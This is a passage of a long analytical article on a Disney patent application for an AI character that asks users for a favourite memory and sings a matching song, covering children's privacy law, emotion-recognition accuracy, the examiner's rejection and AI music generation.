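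No error rate appears in them either. Even a fairly good model would make frequent mistakes on a task with several parts. If it had a 90% chance of getting each of the woman's four features right, and the errors were independent, it would get all four right only about 66% of the time. Some mistakes would be harmless. Missing "summer" would lower memory A's score from 0.60 to 0.40, which would still leave it well ahead. Adding "fear" to a happy story could be more serious, because it might change the mood even if the software still chose the right memory.

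The application also gives no rule for when nothing matches. If the character had only memory B, about dancing in the snow with friends, every score for the woman's story would be zero. Claim 1 covers only cases in which the software finds at least one corresponding feature, so a real character would need some other way to respond.

Gaps like these are normal in patent claims. US law requires an application's description to explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, and the examiner raised no objection on that ground in November 2025. An applicant doesn't normally have to build a working model or test it with users. Disney Research had tested PIPER and Kevin with users, but neither the claims nor the abstract includes results from a similar test of the character that sings about memories.

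## April 2024: publication, and the questions about privacy and reading emotion

The Daily Upside appears to have been the first outlet to cover the 2023 application after the patent office published it in April 2024. Its writer objected that the system would have to store people's memories and infer their feelings, which the writer found more worrying because so much of Disney's audience is children. The writer also doubted that software could tell how people feel from the memories they share. Since then, US and European rules on this kind of data have changed, and researchers have tested emotion recognition more strictly.

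### What the character would remember

The system could keep the user's interaction history and relations such as "loves" or "dislikes", along with the story. According to The Daily Upside, the inventors promise that the memory databases would not retain personally identifying information like age, gender or race.

Leaving out age, gender and race would protect people less than it seems to, because these identify few people on their own, while stories are full of names, places and dates. If a story contains four independent details, each true of one person in 20, only about one person in 160,000 would fit all four. That is enough to pick someone out of a day's visitors to a theme park.

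Stories also reveal the details that the database leaves out. A user who says her favourite memory is her quinceañera reveals her gender, a minimum age and probably something about her family's origins. A child who talks about starting school last week reveals their age to within a year or so.

Reducing the story to memory features would help protect the user's privacy, because a list like "family elder, water, fishing, summer" describes millions of people. But features that general also make for a weak match with the character's memories, so Disney would have a reason to keep more specific ones. The interaction history adds to the privacy risk, because the system can't add a second conversation to the first without recognising the user, whether by an account, a phone, a wristband or a voice, and this links even a vague list of features to a known person.

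The stories can also describe people who never agreed to appear in a Disney database, such as the grandfather who went fishing. That example is harmless, but a girl might say that her best day was the one when her stepfather moved out. A "dislikes" link from her to "stepfather" would be a record about a man who has never spoken to the character, and removing the girl's age and gender would not protect him.

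The Daily Upside slightly overstated the need for storage when it wrote that the system must retain users' memories to work as intended. Claim 1 doesn't require a history of the user. To produce one song, the software needs the story for perhaps a minute and could then delete it. A history might improve later songs, but Disney's PIPER study found only weak evidence that children like a robot more when it remembers them.

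### A child's story under US law

The main US law here is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces through a rule. Online services directed to children under 13 must tell parents what personal information they collect and, in the FTC's words, "obtain verifiable parental consent before collecting such information". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the rule also covers operators who actually know they are collecting data from a child under 13.

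An app with a singing Disney character would probably count as directed to children, so the rule would apply even if Disney did not store ages or know how old a particular user was. The rule has treated a recording of a child's voice as personal information since 2013. It also covers facts about a child once a company combines them with an identifier, such as an account name, so it would cover a holiday story in a child's interaction history.

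In April 2025 the FTC published its first major revision of the rule since 2013. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025), so the revised rule is now fully in effect.

A new exception for voice recordings could help Disney. Morrison Foerster's *COPPA Rule Updates Are Here (for Now)* explains that a company may record a child's voice without a parent's consent if it collects no other personal information, uses the recording only to respond to the child's specific request, and deletes it immediately afterwards. A character that recorded one memory, sang one song and immediately deleted both might qualify. The "specific request" condition could be a problem, because in claim 1 the character makes the request. Disney would need a parent's consent to keep a lasting history tied to a particular child.

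Even with consent, Disney could not keep the history indefinitely. Keller and Heckman, another law firm, point out that companies may not do this with children's data, and the revised rule requires a written retention policy with a time period. A character that greeted a 16-year-old with a story she had told at six would need a very long retention period, about ten years. Disney would also need separate consent before disclosing children's stories to an outside company for training AI, because Morrison Foerster list this among the disclosures that a service can do without. Parents can also ask to see what a service has collected, so the girl's remark about her stepfather might reach her mother.

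It is less clear how COPPA applies in a theme park, because it covers websites and online services. An app is plainly an online service, and the FTC has long treated internet-connected toys as online services too. An Audio-Animatronic that processed speech on its own computer might fall outside the rule, but one that sent recordings to a remote server would be harder to exempt.

In September 2025 the Justice Department, on a referral from the FTC, filed a COPPA complaint against Disney over children's videos the company had uploaded to YouTube. The FTC alleged that Disney had chosen the audience setting for whole channels instead of checking each video, so some children's videos were labeled "not made for kids". YouTube then collected young viewers' data for targeted advertising without their parents' consent. According to Axios' *Disney will pay $10M to settle children's privacy lawsuit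 with FTC* (2025), Disney conceded an administrative error, and most of the videos showed celebrities reading stories early in the pandemic. A federal judge later approved a settlement that, according to the FTC, requires Disney to pay $10 million, follow COPPA and review the labels on its videos.

The mistake in the case was in deciding which products were for children. Disney would have to make the same decision about a singing character before it knew whether to ask for a parent's consent, and a further violation would now also breach a court order. The case did not involve AI or voice recordings, and it is poor evidence of how Disney would treat a child's memories.

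New York and California have laws on companion chatbots that could also apply. New York's, in force since November 2025, covers AI systems that simulate a human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a conversation on personal matters. California's, in force since January 2026, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, at least in some situations, to tell users that they are talking to an AI. A character would probably fall outside both laws if it sang to a user once and kept no memory of the exchange, but it could easily be covered if it asked about the user's favourite memory and returned to it for years.

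### Europe's rules on emotion recognition

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, meaning data about the body or behaviour, such as a face or a voice. The rules on emotion recognition therefore apply to software that infers from the tone of a woman's voice that she is sad, but probably not to software that infers it from a sentence she typed. Claim 1 would cover a character that uses either method, but claim 3 covers only one that uses the voice, because it makes the mood of the song depend on prosody.

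Since 2 August 2026, anyone who operates an emotion recognition system in the EU has had to tell the people exposed to it, including children, that it is in use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a message shown before a computer game, warning players that the game records their faces and captures their emotions. At Disneyland Paris, a sign at the entrance to an attraction might be enough, if children could understand it.

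Emotion recognition also counts as high-risk under the Act, except in workplaces and education, where the Act generally bans it, so a toy that is legal at home could be illegal in a classroom. The heavier duties for high-risk systems were also due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports.

The Act also requires companies to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. This duty applies even to a character that ignores tone of voice. In its guidelines, the European Commission lists humanoid robots and AI companions as examples and says the notice should be child-friendly wherever children may meet the system. The notice is somewhat at odds with Disney's aim for the character to come across as an individual,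 although a good scriptwriter could probably work it into the greeting. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### How software reads a mood

To infer emotion from prosody, software usually cuts a recording into very short slices and measures features of each one, such as pitch, loudness and the balance of high and low frequencies. Newer systems leave this to a neural network already trained on thousands of hours of speech. Lachmann, Israelsson and colleagues (2026) used two such networks in *Not all Blends are Equal*. Each produces 1,024 numbers for every 20 milliseconds of speech, or about 256,000 for a five-second sentence. The software then summarises these numbers, for example by their averages and spread, and a classifier trained on labelled recordings picks the most likely emotion from a fixed list.

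To infer emotion from words, software transcribes the speech and then has a language model judge the text. Analyzing the words and analyzing the voice each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. A loud, fast voice may express delight or fury, and the words usually make clear which. A phrase like "It was fine" is ambiguous in a transcript, but the speaker's tone can clarify what it means.

Papers on emotion in speech often report accuracies above 90%, but many of the tests behind those figures were too easy. Researchers commonly hire a few actors to record every emotion, then split the clips at random into training and test sets. The same voices end up in both, so a model can do well by learning how each actor sounds when angry or sad. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) trained seven published model designs with the usual random split, then with a test set of new speakers.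 Accuracy fell in all 21 of their main comparisons, by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points.

| Model | Recordings | Familiar speakers | New speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained speech network (wav2vec2) | EMO-DB, 10 speakers | 96.8% | 89.9% |
| Pre-trained speech network (wav2vec2) | SAVEE, 4 speakers | 84.4% | 58.8% |
| EmoFormer | EARS, 107 speakers | 80.4% | 49.6% |
| Small network trained from scratch | SAVEE, 4 speakers | 88.1% | 25.0% |

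Each of these tests had seven emotions, so guessing would score about 14%. SAVEE is an extreme case, because a model trained on so few speakers has little chance of learning how sadness sounds in general. The pre-trained network held up much better than the others, which suggests that training on many voices helps.

In a theme park, nearly every user would be a new speaker. A toy at home could improve by learning its owner's voice, but it would then have to keep information about that voice. The revised COPPA rule, as quoted in InfoLawGroup's *Little Data, Big Requirements*, counts as personal information any biometric identifier "that can be used for the automated or semi-automated recognition of an individual", and gives voiceprints as an example. If emotion models work partly by recognising the speaker, as Baah-Mensah and Owusu found, the numbers they compute could come close to a voiceprint,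 even though measuring whether a child sounds excited is not the same as taking one.

Emotion is harder to recognise in ordinary speech than in acted speech. In a 2025 challenge based on podcast clips, systems had to choose among eight emotions. The training set alone had 66,992 clips, according to *Enhancing Speech Emotion Recognition with Multi-Task Learning and Dynamic Feature Fusion* (2025). The organisers' baseline system was right 47.5% of the time, and the best system in *Lessons Learnt* (2025), which used both the sound and a transcript, reached 60.5%. Its macro-F1 was only 0.355. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives every emotion equal weight, however rare, so the low score means the system did badly on some of them.

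The choice of measure can make emotion recognition look much more accurate, as a small test in a Chinese spine clinic shows. *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026) gives results for 65 remarks by patients and relatives. The two best models each labelled 40 correctly, or 61.5%. A program that always gave the most common label would have got 38 right. The same models scored 87.2% on another measure, which checks each of the six emotions separately and so gives credit for every emotion that a model correctly left out.

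### Children and mixed feelings

Results for children vary widely with the model and the material. *ChildVox* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six speech and audio models on children's recordings labelled as angry, happy, neutral or sad. Macro-F1 scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.89. The top score is good, but telling four clear-cut emotions apart is much easier than identifying the feelings in a real memory. The best of the six models scored only 0.45 on wordless sounds from people, including adults, who speak little or not at all. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, with no special training, scored about 0.22 on a smaller version of that test, which had six categories. Newer general models may do better.

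Transcripts of children's speech also contain many errors. The best system that Feng and colleagues tested got about 15% of words wrong when schoolchildren talked to a virtual science tutor. The error rate was about 40% in recordings of the parts of autism assessments that covered emotions and social difficulties. A character that mishears "I missed my grandma" as "I kissed my grandma" would choose the wrong mood even if it understood language well.

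Adding a camera may not help much. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (2026), an audit of five models that read emotion from faces, found that they performed near chance on video of children's spontaneous expressions. Children move about and talk, as they would when telling a character a story, and talking changes the shape of the face more than the emotion does.

Favourite memories often bring mixed feelings. Nostalgia, for example, combines pleasure in the past with sadness that it is over, but most emotion software has to choose one or the other. Lachmann and colleagues recorded 58 actors using their faces, bodies and wordless sounds to express single emotions and pairs of emotions, including mostly happy with some sadness and the reverse. When tested on actors absent from its training data, the best model identified exactly the right emotion or pair in 33% of clips. For the pairs, the best result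 for also getting the balance right was 18%.

Both figures are better than they look, because the first task had 16 possible answers and the second had 30. People found it hard too, and in an earlier experiment with 18 of the actors, human judges correctly named both emotions in a pair 43% of the time. Nobody in these tests heard a story, and a sentence about a dead grandfather would have made many of the answers easier. Still, a character that relied on tone alone would often miss the difference between a happy memory and a wistful one.

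### Asking instead of guessing

Disney has a good answer to much of this. A song in the wrong mood is a small harm that lasts a minute or two, and some users would find it funny. The character could also ask, as a friend might, "Was that a happy day, or does it make you a bit sad now?"

The claims from Kennedy and colleagues allow this, since a feeling the user names could set the mood modifier. Asking also handles nostalgia better than a classifier does, because someone can answer, "Happy, but I miss him." If the software used only the words of the answer, the character could probably avoid the EU's rules on emotion recognition.

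It wouldn't always work. A four-year-old may have no words for a mixed feeling and may agree with whatever the character suggests. And some children, when asked about their favourite memory, will describe something that needs an adult's attention rather than a song, whatever its mood.

The argument that the harm is small also applies only to the song. If the software mistook a boy's nervous laugh for contempt and recorded that he disliked his grandmother, the mistake would remain after the performance and could affect later songs. The boy and his parents might never notice it. Deleting the story after the song would prevent this, and the boy could tell it again.

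## November 2025: the patent examiner's rejection and what followed

On 14 November 2025, 32 months after Disney filed its memory-and-song application, the examiner Hien Duong rejected all 20 claims. Duong decided that every claim would have been obvious from earlier documents and was for an abstract idea, which a US patent cannot cover. Duong also found that 12 claims overlapped too much with the companion application, and objected to the abstract because it had 152 words and the limit is 150.

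Duong found no single earlier document that contained everything in claim 1, and so had to combine several to arrive at the invention. Lack of novelty was therefore not among the grounds for rejection.

### Songwriting with pen and paper

US courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, because a patent on an idea could block a whole field. The usual test comes from *Alice v. CLS Bank*, a 2014 Supreme Court decision. A judge first asks whether the claim is directed to an abstract idea. If it is, the judge asks whether the rest of the claim adds something inventive. Merely carrying out the idea on a computer doesn't count.

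The patent office divides the first question in two. The examiner checks whether the claim contains an abstract idea, such as a process people can carry out in their heads, and then whether the claim puts the idea to practical use, for instance by making a computer work better.

Duong identified three steps of claim 1 as mental processes that a person could do in the mind or with pen and paper: finding the character's matching memories, choosing the mood and producing the composition. Duong treated the processor, the memory and the trained model as generic equipment, and described drawing out the user's story and delivering the finished work as "simply data gathering steps".

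The pen-and-paper argument is better than it may sound. A human songwriter could listen to the woman who went fishing with her grandfather, remember a summer on a grandmother's boat, decide that the song should be warm and unhurried, and write it. Those are the steps of claim 1 in the same order, and the claim includes no technique that only a computer would use.

Duong spent much less effort on the narrower claims. He reasonably called claim 3 a mental process, since people often hear sadness in a voice. Claims 6 and 7 limit the composition to music, choreography, a poem or lyrics. Duong also called this data gathering, which is a strange way to describe choreography. But the claims probably would have been rejected anyway, because people can write poems in their heads too.

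The most helpful precedent for Disney is probably *McRO v. Bandai* (2016), which also involved animated characters. Animators used to set a character's mouth positions largely by hand and eye. McRO's patents instead used rules to calculate the positions from the timing of the sounds in the speech. The Federal Circuit, the court that hears patent appeals, upheld the claims because the rules were specific and differed from what animators did. Disney's claims have no comparable rules for matching memories or setting a mood.

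The same court made it harder to patent uses of machine learning in April 2025, when it held in *Recentive v. Fox* that applying ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data is not enough for a patent. That case concerned patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and television programmes. Disney's claim 1 doesn't specify a type of model, only "a trained machine learning (ML) model".

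The patent office's leadership, however, was discouraging this kind of rejection. On 4 August 2025, Charles Kim, the deputy commissioner for patents, reminded examiners of software applications not to treat a step as mental if nobody could practically perform it in their head. In close cases, they were to reject a claim only if it was more likely than not to be ineligible.

In September a panel led by the office's director, John Squires, went further in *Ex parte Desjardins*. It threw out an abstract-idea rejection of a Google DeepMind patent application for training one model on a series of tasks so that it doesn't lose its ability at the earlier ones. The panel accepted that the training improved the model itself. The office made the decision binding on its examiners on 4 November 2025. Duong's rejection came ten days later and doesn't mention the decision.

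*Desjardins* helps Disney less than the timing might suggest, because DeepMind's claims covered a change in how a model learns, while Disney's claim 1 uses a model that is already trained. Disney could argue that its invention fixes a technical fault, citing the inventors' complaint, quoted by The Daily Upside, about the "crude ability" of earlier AI music. But the claims must reflect the improvement, and no step in claim 1 would make the music less crude. Disney would have a stronger argument if it claimed a detailed method of comparing the user's memories with the character's, particularly one that no songwriter would use.

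### The family photo and the healthy weight

An examiner who relies on several earlier documents must explain why a skilled person would have combined them. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), that reason can come from common sense as well as from the documents.

Duong relied mainly on a Microsoft application, *Automatic Song Generation* (2020). Microsoft received the patent in January 2021 (Luan, Liao and colleagues, *Automatic song generation*, 2021). The system takes words, a picture, a video or a sound recording from the user and works out a "creation intention", which includes the theme, the emotion and the main things the song should mention.

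In the inventors' main example, the user supplies a photo of a group of people. The software recognises the faces, estimates ages and genders, and infers that the group is a family. Because the people look happy and are outdoors, it also infers that the user wants a song celebrating the family's happiness.

The software then picks lyrics from a tagged collection or has a neural network write them. To make the tune, it can split the lyrics into segments, choose a fragment of an existing melody for each, and check that neighbouring fragments join smoothly. A synthetic voice can sing the result, and the user can supply recordings to make it sound like a particular person. Luan and colleagues describe how to make the melody, which Disney's claims leave out.

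They don't describe a character with memories, so Duong cited an Amazon patent for that, *Question answering system* (Mishra and Naamad, 2020). It describes a voice assistant that stores facts in a graph, where the points are people, places and things and the links are their relationships. The main example is the question "do I have a healthy weight?" The assistant can work out the answer from height and weight, or less reliably from waistline and gender. If it doesn't have the user's weight, it asks for it.

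| Part of claim 1 | What Duong relied on | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| A store of the character's memories | The graph of facts in Mishra and Naamad | Poorly: the facts are not a character's past |
| The character draws a memory out of the user | The photo in Luan and colleagues | Poorly: no character asks for it |
| A trained model predicts the memory's features | Software that infers a happy family from the photo | Well |
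| The software finds matching features in the character's memories | Lyrics written to suit the user's intention | Poorly: the software consults no character |
| The software sets a mood | The emotion in the user's intention | Well |
| The software produces the composition from the mood and the character's features | Lyrics chosen by their tags | Partly: the mood is there, but not the character |
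| The software provides the composition to the character | The same lyrics | Poorly: they go to a screen or loudspeaker |

Examiners give the words of a claim their broadest reasonable meaning, so "reminiscence" might cover a family photo, since it records a memory. The phrase "elicit, using the AIIC" is harder to apply to an uploaded photo, because the user supplies the memory without a character drawing it out.

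Duong could have made this part of the case stronger with the same two documents. Luan and colleagues' system also accepts speech, and Mishra and Naamad's assistant asks its users questions. Together they come close to a machine that asks someone a question and turns the answer into a song, although the assistant asks for the person's weight rather than a memory.

Disney's own earlier character-as-a-service application, public since 2018, would have been an even better reference, but Duong's rejection doesn't rely on it. It describes a character that remembers its users and may hear their stories. Combined with Microsoft's song software, it would supply most of claim 1, but not the comparison between the user's story and something in the character's past.

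The main difficulty for the examiner is that the rejection treats the character's memories as two different things. Duong admitted that Luan and colleagues had no store of a character's memories and filled the gap with Amazon's graph of facts about the world. But for claim 2, which allows people or software to create the memories, Duong pointed to Microsoft's collection of existing song lyrics.

Duong had a possible answer to this in the long-standing rule that storing new information in a known machine doesn't make the machine new, just as printing a different story doesn't create a new kind of book. On that view, a graph of a princess's childhood is the same invention as a graph of body weights. Disney could reply that the content matters because it shapes the song, and I expect that reply would carry some weight.

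The Microsoft document contains a closer parallel to Disney's matching step than the Amazon graph does. Its software compares the theme and emotion of the user's input with the tags on stored lyrics and picks the lyrics that match. Replacing those lyrics with a character's stored memories would give most of Disney's step. The obviousness case depends on whether a skilled person in 2022 would have thought of making that change, which Duong didn't address.

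Duong's reason for combining the documents was "to improve user's experience". Mishra and Naamad use nearly those words, but they are writing about reliable sources and how many questions the assistant has to ask. Improving the user's experience is a very weak reason to put a graph of facts into a song generator, because almost any change to any product could do that.

Some of the narrower claims are weaker than claim 1. Luan and colleagues analyse the sound of speech to determine emotion, which is very close to the use of prosody in claim 3. The Amazon graph has no cycles, so it fits claim 9, though the rejection misspells "acyclic" as "acrylic". Claim 10 has a better chance because it requires a second graph, for the user's memory, and the Amazon passage that Duong cites describes only one.

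### A language model, and a close date

For claim 8, in which a large language model writes the lyrics, Duong added a third document, US 2024/0095463 by Leary and others, citing its use of one large language model for many language tasks without retraining. This is a sensible reason to use such a model, and a much better one than "user's experience". The Leary application probably led to an Nvidia patent on language models that Patent Leaderboard's *Ryan Leary*, a list of one inventor's patents, dates to 5 August 2025.

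Leary's application was published in 2024, after Disney had filed. It can still count against Disney, because US law treats a published application as earlier work from the day it was filed. Judging by its number, it was published in about March 2024, a few weeks before Disney's. Applications are usually published 18 months after the first filing, which would put Leary's first filing in about September 2022. Disney probably filed a provisional application in about October 2022, so Leary may have filed only a month earlier.

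Disney would gain little by winning that race. People had been publishing poems by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, since 2020, so Duong could easily have found a replacement.

Other companies had patented similar ideas. *Method and system for interactive song generation* (Ackerman, Loker and Cassion, 2022) describes software from the start-up WaveAI that suggests lyrics and melodies while a user writes a song. In another Microsoft patent, Huang, Cui and colleagues select a melody based on the user's emotion or surroundings, which resembles the mood modifier. The summaries of these two patents mention no character with memories of its own. The character's past is therefore Disney's best argument that it had invented something, and a broad claim to personalised songs would have had little chance.

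### The overlap with the companion application

The third ground was double patenting. The rule against it stops a company from extending its protection with a second patent on an obvious variation of its own invention. Duong concluded that the companion claims from Fidaleo and colleagues contained every element of the 12 song claims.

That is wrong for claim 1, based on the wording. The companion's first claim has no mood modifier or creative composition, and its output is a conversational reply. Duong's list is also inconsistent, because it includes claim 8, which covers lyrics generated by a language model, but omits claim 7, which covers lyrics generated by any means. If the narrower claim is an obvious variation, the broader one must be too.

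Disney could have argued these points, but filing a terminal disclaimer was easier. The patent office approves this form automatically if the applicant fills it in correctly online. Disney would give up any part of the song patent's term that extended beyond the companion patent's, and could enforce the song patent only while it owned both. This prevents Disney from selling the two patents to different companies that could each sue the same competitor.

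Disney filed both applications on 9 March 2023, so both patents would normally expire on 9 March 2043. US law adds time to a patent when the patent office is slow. The office is supposed to send a first decision within 14 months, but it took about 18 months longer than that on the song application. The extra time could extend a song patent to about September 2044, but under the disclaimer it would end earlier if the companion patent expired sooner.

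### What Disney probably did next

An applicant normally has three months to answer a rejection like this one and can pay for up to three more. Disney had to reply by 14 May 2026 at the latest, or the application would lapse. Prosecution Insights' record, last updated on 19 April, shows no reply, but Disney still had 25 days left then, and tracking sites don't always record replies immediately.

US patent 12,731,056, dated 8 September 2026, is the best evidence that Disney replied. If it came from the 2023 application, as its subject and date suggest, Duong must have accepted the claims by about midsummer, because the applicant then has to pay a fee and the office needs several weeks to issue the patent. That left little time for a final rejection and another round of argument. Disney more likely sent one reply, with narrower claims and a terminal disclaimer, which Duong accepted.

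That would not be unusual for this examiner. Duong had allowed 480 of 643 finished applications, or 75%. Prosecution Insights puts the allowance rate at 98% when the applicant had an interview with the examiner. An interview may help, but lawyers may also be more likely to ask for one when they are already close to agreement. A grant exactly three and a half years after filing would have taken five months longer than Duong's median.

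If the October 2026 publication is a continuation, it also fits this account. Companies often accept narrow claims to get a patent quickly, then seek broader ones in a continuation.

The wording of the granted claims matters more than the date. Moving the two graphs of claim 10 into claim 1 would have been an obvious way to get around the Amazon document. That alone would not have overcome the abstract-idea rejection, because Duong considered claim 10 a mental process too. Disney may have added technical detail from the description, or persuaded Duong that *Desjardins* changed the result.

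Duong called the companion application "co-pending" in November 2025, so it was still pending then. The September patent does not show whether Disney was also granted a patent on the companion application. Patent Center, the patent office's public database, has the files for both.

### What the patent would let Disney stop

A granted patent would let Disney stop others from building the character, but it would not give Disney permission to build it. Disney could infringe Microsoft's patent, *Automatic Song Generation*, which should last until April 2038 if Microsoft keeps paying the fees. Claim 1, as published in 2020, covers software that works out what kind of song a user wants, generates the lyrics and produces a melody to match. If the granted version is similar, Disney might need a licence for a singing character.

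Even if Disney's claim 1 had survived unchanged, it would not cover Suno Scenes, a feature of the music app Suno. According to PetaPixel's *This AI Music App Will Create a Song Based on Your Photo* (2024), Suno Scenes turns a user's photos and videos into a song. It might infer a theme and a mood, but no character asks for the photo or compares it with a memory of its own.

A rival theme park's robot dragon would infringe if it asked visitors for a memory, matched the answer with something from its own youth, and produced a song from the match and a suitable mood. An actor in a dragon costume could do the same without infringing, because the claim requires a computer.

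Disney would find it harder to prove that a dragon run by a single large language model infringes the patent. The dragon's owner could write its life story into the model's instructions, add the visitor's story, and ask for a song. Disney would have to convince a court that a page of text is a "memory data structure", and that the model identified matching features and determined a mood before it wrote the song. The model might do something equivalent internally, but that would be difficult to prove. It was natural to describe these as separate steps in March 2023, but by 2026 a competitor could have one model do the whole job, which makes the patent easier to avoid.

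Disney's reply to Duong could narrow the patent further. If Disney argued that a photo is not a "reminiscence" to get past Microsoft's document, a court would normally hold it to that argument in a later lawsuit, even one over a character that asked visitors for their holiday pictures.

Competitors could also challenge the patent. Until 8 June 2027, nine months after the grant, anyone other than Disney can ask the patent office to review it on almost any ground, including that it covers an abstract idea. After that, challenges at the patent office can rely only on earlier patents and publications, such as those from Ackerman and colleagues or Huang and colleagues. A court can consider the abstract-idea question at any time during a lawsuit, and neither Kim's reminder nor *Desjardins* binds it. The judge would apply *Alice* and *Recentive*, under which Disney's original claim 1 would probably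 fail.

The patent would have no effect outside the United States. To stop someone else from using a singing dragon in Paris, Disney would need a French or European patent, and in Tokyo it would need a Japanese one.

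## 2024 to 2026: what AI music can do, and whether songs from memories move people

When Kennedy and colleagues complained that AI-generated music had "only crude ability to mimic traditionally composed music", they were right, but AI music soon improved. In 2020 the best-known system, Jukebox, could produce full songs with singing, but the sound quality was poor and a song took hours to make. Much better systems arrived within months of each other in early 2023, according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026). Disney filed its application on 9 March that year. Some systems now generate music faster than it plays, which matters for a character that meets visitors in person.

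### From lyrics to a sung recording

Companies that sell song generators disclose only part of how they work. *YuE2* (2026) describes an openly available model from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and several partners. It needs lyrics and a description of the style. For the woman who went fishing with her grandfather, these might be eight lines about a summer on a boat and the words "warm, unhurried folk song". The model then works in four steps:

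1. It writes a score in a text notation, with the tempo, key, chords, melody and sections. It predicts one symbol at a time, much as a language model predicts the next word.
2. It expands the score into a string of codes, 25 for each second of music, chosen from a list of 32,768. The codes carry musical detail that is awkward to write in a score. A three-minute song needs 4,500 of them.
3. It generates a fuller description of the sound, with 64 numbers for every code. It starts from random noise and refines the whole song at once.
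4. A decoder converts the numbers into a stereo recording.

The third step is the least intuitive. During training, the researchers take the numbers that describe a real recording and mix them with noise:

mixture = (1 − t) × recording + t × noise

The mixture ranges from pure music when t is 0 to pure noise when t is 1. The model learns to predict the noise minus the recording, which is the direction from music to noise. To make a new song, it starts with pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction. The lyrics, the score and the codes guide every step, so the noise becomes a song about a boat.

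The researchers trained the model on about 346,000 hours of music, or 39 years of continuous play. Recordings don't usually come with scores, so a separate program transcribed them first.

A music model seems to make better songs when it writes a score before making any sound. When music experts compared songs the same model made with and without a score, they preferred the version with a score 49.3% of the time and the version without 34.6% of the time, and the rest were ties. With the best of eight attempts for each song, the experts preferred the model to version 4.5 of the music app Suno and were almost evenly split between the model and Suno's version 5.

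The model can also follow a score that someone else supplies. Disney's composers could probably write a few dozen tunes in the style of a character's films and have the software sing new lyrics to them. That would provide the melody, which the claims include no method for producing.

### Can listeners tell?

The most widely quoted result comes from a survey commissioned by the streaming service Deezer (2025). In the survey, 9,000 adults in eight countries heard two AI songs and one human one and had to identify which were AI-generated. Deezer reported that 97% failed.

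That figure is less impressive than it looks. Deezer doesn't explain the scoring, but if one mistake counted as failure, about 88% of people would have failed by tossing a coin for each song. The reported figure is higher, which suggests that the songs misled people rather than just leaving them to guess. All three were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). Three songs are far too few to represent AI or human music.

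In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) ran a better test, pairing songs that Suno users had shared on Reddit with songs by independent artists. Each of 308 listeners judged four pairs, and for each pair could name one song as AI-generated or answer "both", "neither" or "can't tell".

When listeners tried to pick the AI song from a random pair, they were right 53% of the time, no better than guessing. When the two songs were similar, they were right 66% of the time, or 75% if the songs had lyrics. Many explained their choices by the singing or the words. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years or already knew about AI music did better. But the newest Suno song in the test dates from February 2025, and current ones are probably harder to spot.

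A singing robot doesn't have to pass this test, because nobody will mistake it for a human songwriter. Disney has more reason to care whether people enjoy a song less when they know software made it. Earlier research on this is mixed. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025), 178 people each rated 18 AI-generated instrumentals. The researchers told one group that the music was by AI and another that it came from film soundtracks. They told a third group that some of it was human-made and asked them to guess which.

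People's general attitude to AI was the best predictor of how much they liked the music and how strongly they felt about it. Once the researchers accounted for attitude, the AI label made no clear difference. So a notice that the character is an AI, which EU law would usually require, may not spoil the song for most people. The music in the test had no lyrics, though, and a listener might well feel differently about software that sings about her grandfather.

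Uploads of AI music have grown much faster than its audience. According to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October 2026, more than half of all new music on peak days. A year earlier the figure was about 50,000. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams on the service. Deezer found that up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning someone had inflated the count, typically to collect royalties.

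The audience is small partly because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. Still, few people seem to look for songs that a stranger generated. This is little evidence about a song meant for one listener, who supplied the story.

### What the character would add

Anyone can already turn a personal story into a song. Suno's *Introducing v6* (September 2026) gives the example request "Make a song based on this image, this audio, and my journal entry". Only paying users can use the two best versions of the model, but a smaller one is open to everybody. A person could type in the story about the lake and get a finished song without visiting a theme park.

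Disney's character would ask users for their favourite memory. Many people would never think of asking an app for a song about their grandfather, but might answer a character they have loved since childhood. The character would also reply with something from its own past and could perform the song in a familiar voice. Users couldn't choose a style or reject a bad first attempt unless Disney added a way to do that.

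Some critics object that AI makes creating music too easy. Gil Weinberg, who directs Georgia Tech's music technology centre, argues in the university's *Finding the Right Note* (2026) that "Music should be played, not prompted." His laboratory has built an app that suggests rhymes and song structures but leaves the writing to the user. The objection has less force against Disney's character, because its users want to hear a song rather than make one. But answering a robot's question about a grandfather doesn't require the hard thought that writing a verse about him does.

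### Why songs bring back memories

People often hear a song many times during one period of their lives, in the same places and with the same people, and the song becomes linked to all of these. Music also stirs feelings, and emotional events are easier to remember. Hearing the song decades later can therefore bring back a kitchen or a car journey in surprising detail.

Most research on music and memory concerns familiar songs, so it doesn't directly apply to Disney's idea, where the listener has no history with a song that software has just written. The order of events is also different. A familiar song brings back a memory, whereas Disney's user tells the story before the music starts. The new song has to make her feel something about a memory she already has in mind.

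The song could later become a cue for the memory. A family that played it in the car all year would come to associate it with the lake and with the theme park where they got it.

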